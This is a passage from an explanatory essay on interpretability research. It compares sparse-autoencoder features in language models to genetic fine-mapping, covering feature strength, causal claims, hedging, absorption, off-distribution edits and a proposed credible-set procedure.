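Nothing in the labels favoured gender over occupation, so the preference must have come from the models. In exploratory experiments, researchers have tried to predict such preferences by giving each feature a single number, its *feature strength*. They trained a small language model to distinguish, for example, Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose to see whether it had learned to classify by language or by type of text.

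They did this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and fitted the strengths like chess ratings, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the classifier will follow. For pairs left out of the fitting, the prediction was right 92.4% of the time when they fine-tuned the whole model, and 96.5% of the time when they trained only a linear classifier on the activations, as Marks and colleagues did. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy among the weakest.

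For the linear classifiers, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the average activations. They may therefore have relied more on gender than on occupation because gender changes the activations more. Strengths like these could serve as priors for which of two inseparable features a network has learned, but not for which one determines the correct label.

### Editing a network

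Intervening on a network is much easier than editing DNA in living cells, as geneticists did at *FTO*. A researcher can run the same biography through the network twice, changing only one feature the second time, and measure the output directly. They can repeat this for thousands of biographies. They can also edit the text, for example by replacing "she" with "he".

Such experiments matter because a feature can track a concept without affecting the output, just as a genetic marker can track a trait without affecting it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to write arithmetic expressions. Using an autoencoder, they found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed to finish the sequence. But when they set this feature to its maximum, to zero or to the negative of its maximum, the network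 still wrote the correct number of expressions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three levels of claim, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as an example:

- **Association.** Certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that someone can read the refusal from them, but not that the model uses them.
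- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This holds for the prompts and edits tested, and doesn't show that the model has no other way of refusing.
- **Counterfactual.** For one particular prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse. To say this about an edit nobody has made, a researcher needs a model of what stays fixed.

In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Many were reports of an intervention, worded as if the researchers had found the only mechanism. Joshi and colleagues stress that much of this may reflect the field's loose vocabulary rather than unreliable results.

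They also use the term *equivalence class* for a group of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. Their example is two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and a magnet would reveal which. Variants in perfect LD form an equivalence class for an association study, and like the magnet, editing one letter of the DNA can distinguish them.

### The list of features is learned

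Autoencoder features are less stable than genetic variants, which should be the same in any laboratory that sequences the same DNA. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites research in which only about 30% of features recurred when the researchers retrained an autoencoder with a different random seed.

An autoencoder can also split one concept among many features. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. They generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible. Removing only the best gender feature from a classifier might therefore leave most of the gender information in place.

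The opposite problem is that one feature can combine several concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an autoencoder has too few directions and the concepts are correlated. Suppose it has only one direction for two concepts, and that 30% of inputs contain only the first concept, 10% contain both and the rest contain neither. A direction that represented only the first concept would miss the second whenever both occurred. The squared error is lowest if the direction includes about 0.3 units of the second concept for every unit of the first.

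This *hedging* can occur even when the correlation is weak. In one experiment, the second concept appeared in 20% of inputs that had the first and 10% of those that didn't, which gives an r² of only 0.017. The autoencoder still mixed the two when the penalty on active features was low, but not when it was high. In real language models, hedging decreased as the autoencoders got larger, but it never disappeared, even with 65,536 features.

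Larger autoencoders are more prone to a different error, *absorption*. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of the word "short", which starts with S. An autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by including "starts with S" in its feature for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" feature off for that word. Absorption requires one concept to occur only when the other does. In LD terms, D′ is then 1, although r² may be low. Hedging requires only a nonzero D.

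Both errors could affect SHIFT. If a feature for nursing had absorbed part of the direction for "female", removing the separate gender features would leave that part behind. Removing the nursing feature would also remove information about occupation.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still make these errors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that stronger correlations between concepts helped an autoencoder reconstruct artificial activations but made it slightly worse at detecting individual concepts. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, simple supervised classifiers and one type of autoencoder identified concepts consistently until the correlation between two of them passed 0.5 (an r² of 0.25), then deteriorated. Another type of autoencoder remained consistent at higher correlations.

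Success at removing a bias isn't good evidence that an autoencoder's features are accurate either. Chanin audited a benchmark based on SHIFT that removes the features most associated with the proxy and scores the autoencoder by how much of a classifier's bias disappears. He used artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, so he could check each autoencoder against those concepts. At the benchmark's usual setting, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the benchmark removed 500 features, the more accurate autoencoders tended to score worse.

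Marks and colleagues measured their reported accuracies on biographies with known occupations, so these results don't cast doubt on those accuracies. But a developer without a balanced test set could not use such a benchmark to choose a good autoencoder for SHIFT.

### Edits with side effects

Changing a feature that seems to represent one concept can also affect others. Mueller and colleagues increased the best feature for each concept and measured the effect on every concept. They then divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across their autoencoders and models, so the unintended effects were usually larger in total than the intended one. When they changed two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects came from the individual features and not from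 interactions between them.

The size of the edits may explain part of this. The researchers set each feature to five times its highest observed value, which could put the network into a state that no real sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common ways of editing activations produced unnatural states of this kind.

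They also give a geometric argument for why this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. One biography gives the point (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1). This point is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc and never occurs naturally, even though each of its coordinates is normal.

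This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, but misleading if the edit activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, especially if the output then changes in the way the researcher expected. The edited *FTO* chromosome was also a combination that no population had, but the cell could process it like any other DNA. A network has no training on states outside its usual range, so its response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

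This problem probably affects SHIFT less, because most autoencoder features are zero for most texts. But setting 55 of them to zero at once in a biography full of female pronouns could still create an unusual combination.

Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a training objective that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) instead flags edited activations that lie more than two standard deviations from normal, and treats them as potentially misleading if they substantially affect the output. Another check is to edit the text, because replacing "she" with "he" produces a state in the network that an ordinary biography could also produce.

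### A proposal: credible sets of model features

Fine-mapping suggests a way to handle features that are unstable, split or correlated. The following procedure is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested as a whole.

1. **Collect candidates.** Train several autoencoders with different seeds and sizes, and keep every feature that attribution finds important in any of them.
2. **Group correlated features.** Measure the correlations on general text. In the training biographies, gender and occupation always coincide, so features for both could end up in one group.
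3. **Edit each group jointly.** Remove all its features at once, and set the group aside if the output doesn't change.
4. **Edit the features singly.** Within each remaining group, remove one feature at a time, then restore one at a time while the others stay removed.
5. **Report a credible set for each group** instead of naming one top feature.

Joint edits are necessary because features can substitute for one another. For example, suppose that removing features A and B together lowers the classifier's score for "nurse" by 2. The single edits can then show several patterns:

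| Remove A only | Remove B only | Remove both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | The model uses A, and B is a marker |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | Both contribute |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | Either is enough without the other |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | The model needs both |

A search that removes one feature at a time would miss the third pattern. Attribution estimates the effects of single removals, so it might miss the pattern too. The first step should therefore also include close neighbours of the features that attribution finds.

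The second pattern resembles the one at *FTO*, where four variants may each have an effect. The edits can distinguish joint contributors from alternatives, so anyone reporting a set of features should say which kind it contains.

Grouping also keeps the number of experiments manageable. Pythia's 67 features can be combined in about 10²⁰ ways, including 2,211 pairs. If they formed ten groups, a researcher would need ten joint edits, then single edits only in the groups that mattered.

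In genetics, a PIP mostly reflects the limits of a finite sample. Here, a researcher can measure the effect of an edit almost exactly by using more texts, so the probability attached to a credible set would mainly reflect uncertainty about whether another autoencoder would have produced the same features. To estimate that probability, the researcher could repeat the procedure with different autoencoders and samples of text, match features that point in similar directions, and report the smallest set that contains a feature responsible for most of the group's effect in 95% of the repetitions.

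That figure would measure stability and might not be a calibrated probability. Researchers could check its calibration as geneticists do, using cases with known answers. They would train many classifiers to rely on proxies they had chosen, then count how often the 95% sets contained a feature for the right proxy.

The closest existing tool is the *knockoff*, which geneticists also use, including to find associations that hold across ancestries. For each feature, a researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. The researcher then trains a model to predict the label from the originals and copies together. If an original is much more useful than its copy, it probably contributes something that the other features don't, which is called conditional importance.

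Enkhbayar (2025, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*) applied this to the 512 most active features of a Pythia autoencoder, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. A real feature can fail the test if there is too little data or another feature resembles it, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow.

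Near-duplicates are a particular problem for knockoffs. If two features are almost identical, the copy of the first must match the second, and therefore the first as well. Neither original can then score higher than its copy, however important the pair is. Enkhbayar suggests selecting groups of features first and then refining within them, but leaves this to future work. The test also measures how features relate to the reviews' labels, not to the language model's output, so it can't show which features the model uses. That would require the edits in steps 3 and 4.

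Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying the right group of features may be enough to steer a model, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual features. To stop a classifier using gender, a developer could remove a group of gender features without knowing which of them the classifier relied on. This is safe only if none of those features also carries information about occupation, so the developer should check the classifier's accuracy after removing each group.

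The cause may also be missing from the list, since an autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained. A geneticist often can't detect a missing variant from the association data, but a researcher with a network can check for a missing feature by comparing two kinds of edit. Suppose that changing every reference to gender in a biography lowers the score for "nurse" by 3, while removing all the listed gender features lowers it by only 2. If neither edit has side effects, about a third of the effect comes from something the autoencoders didn't find.
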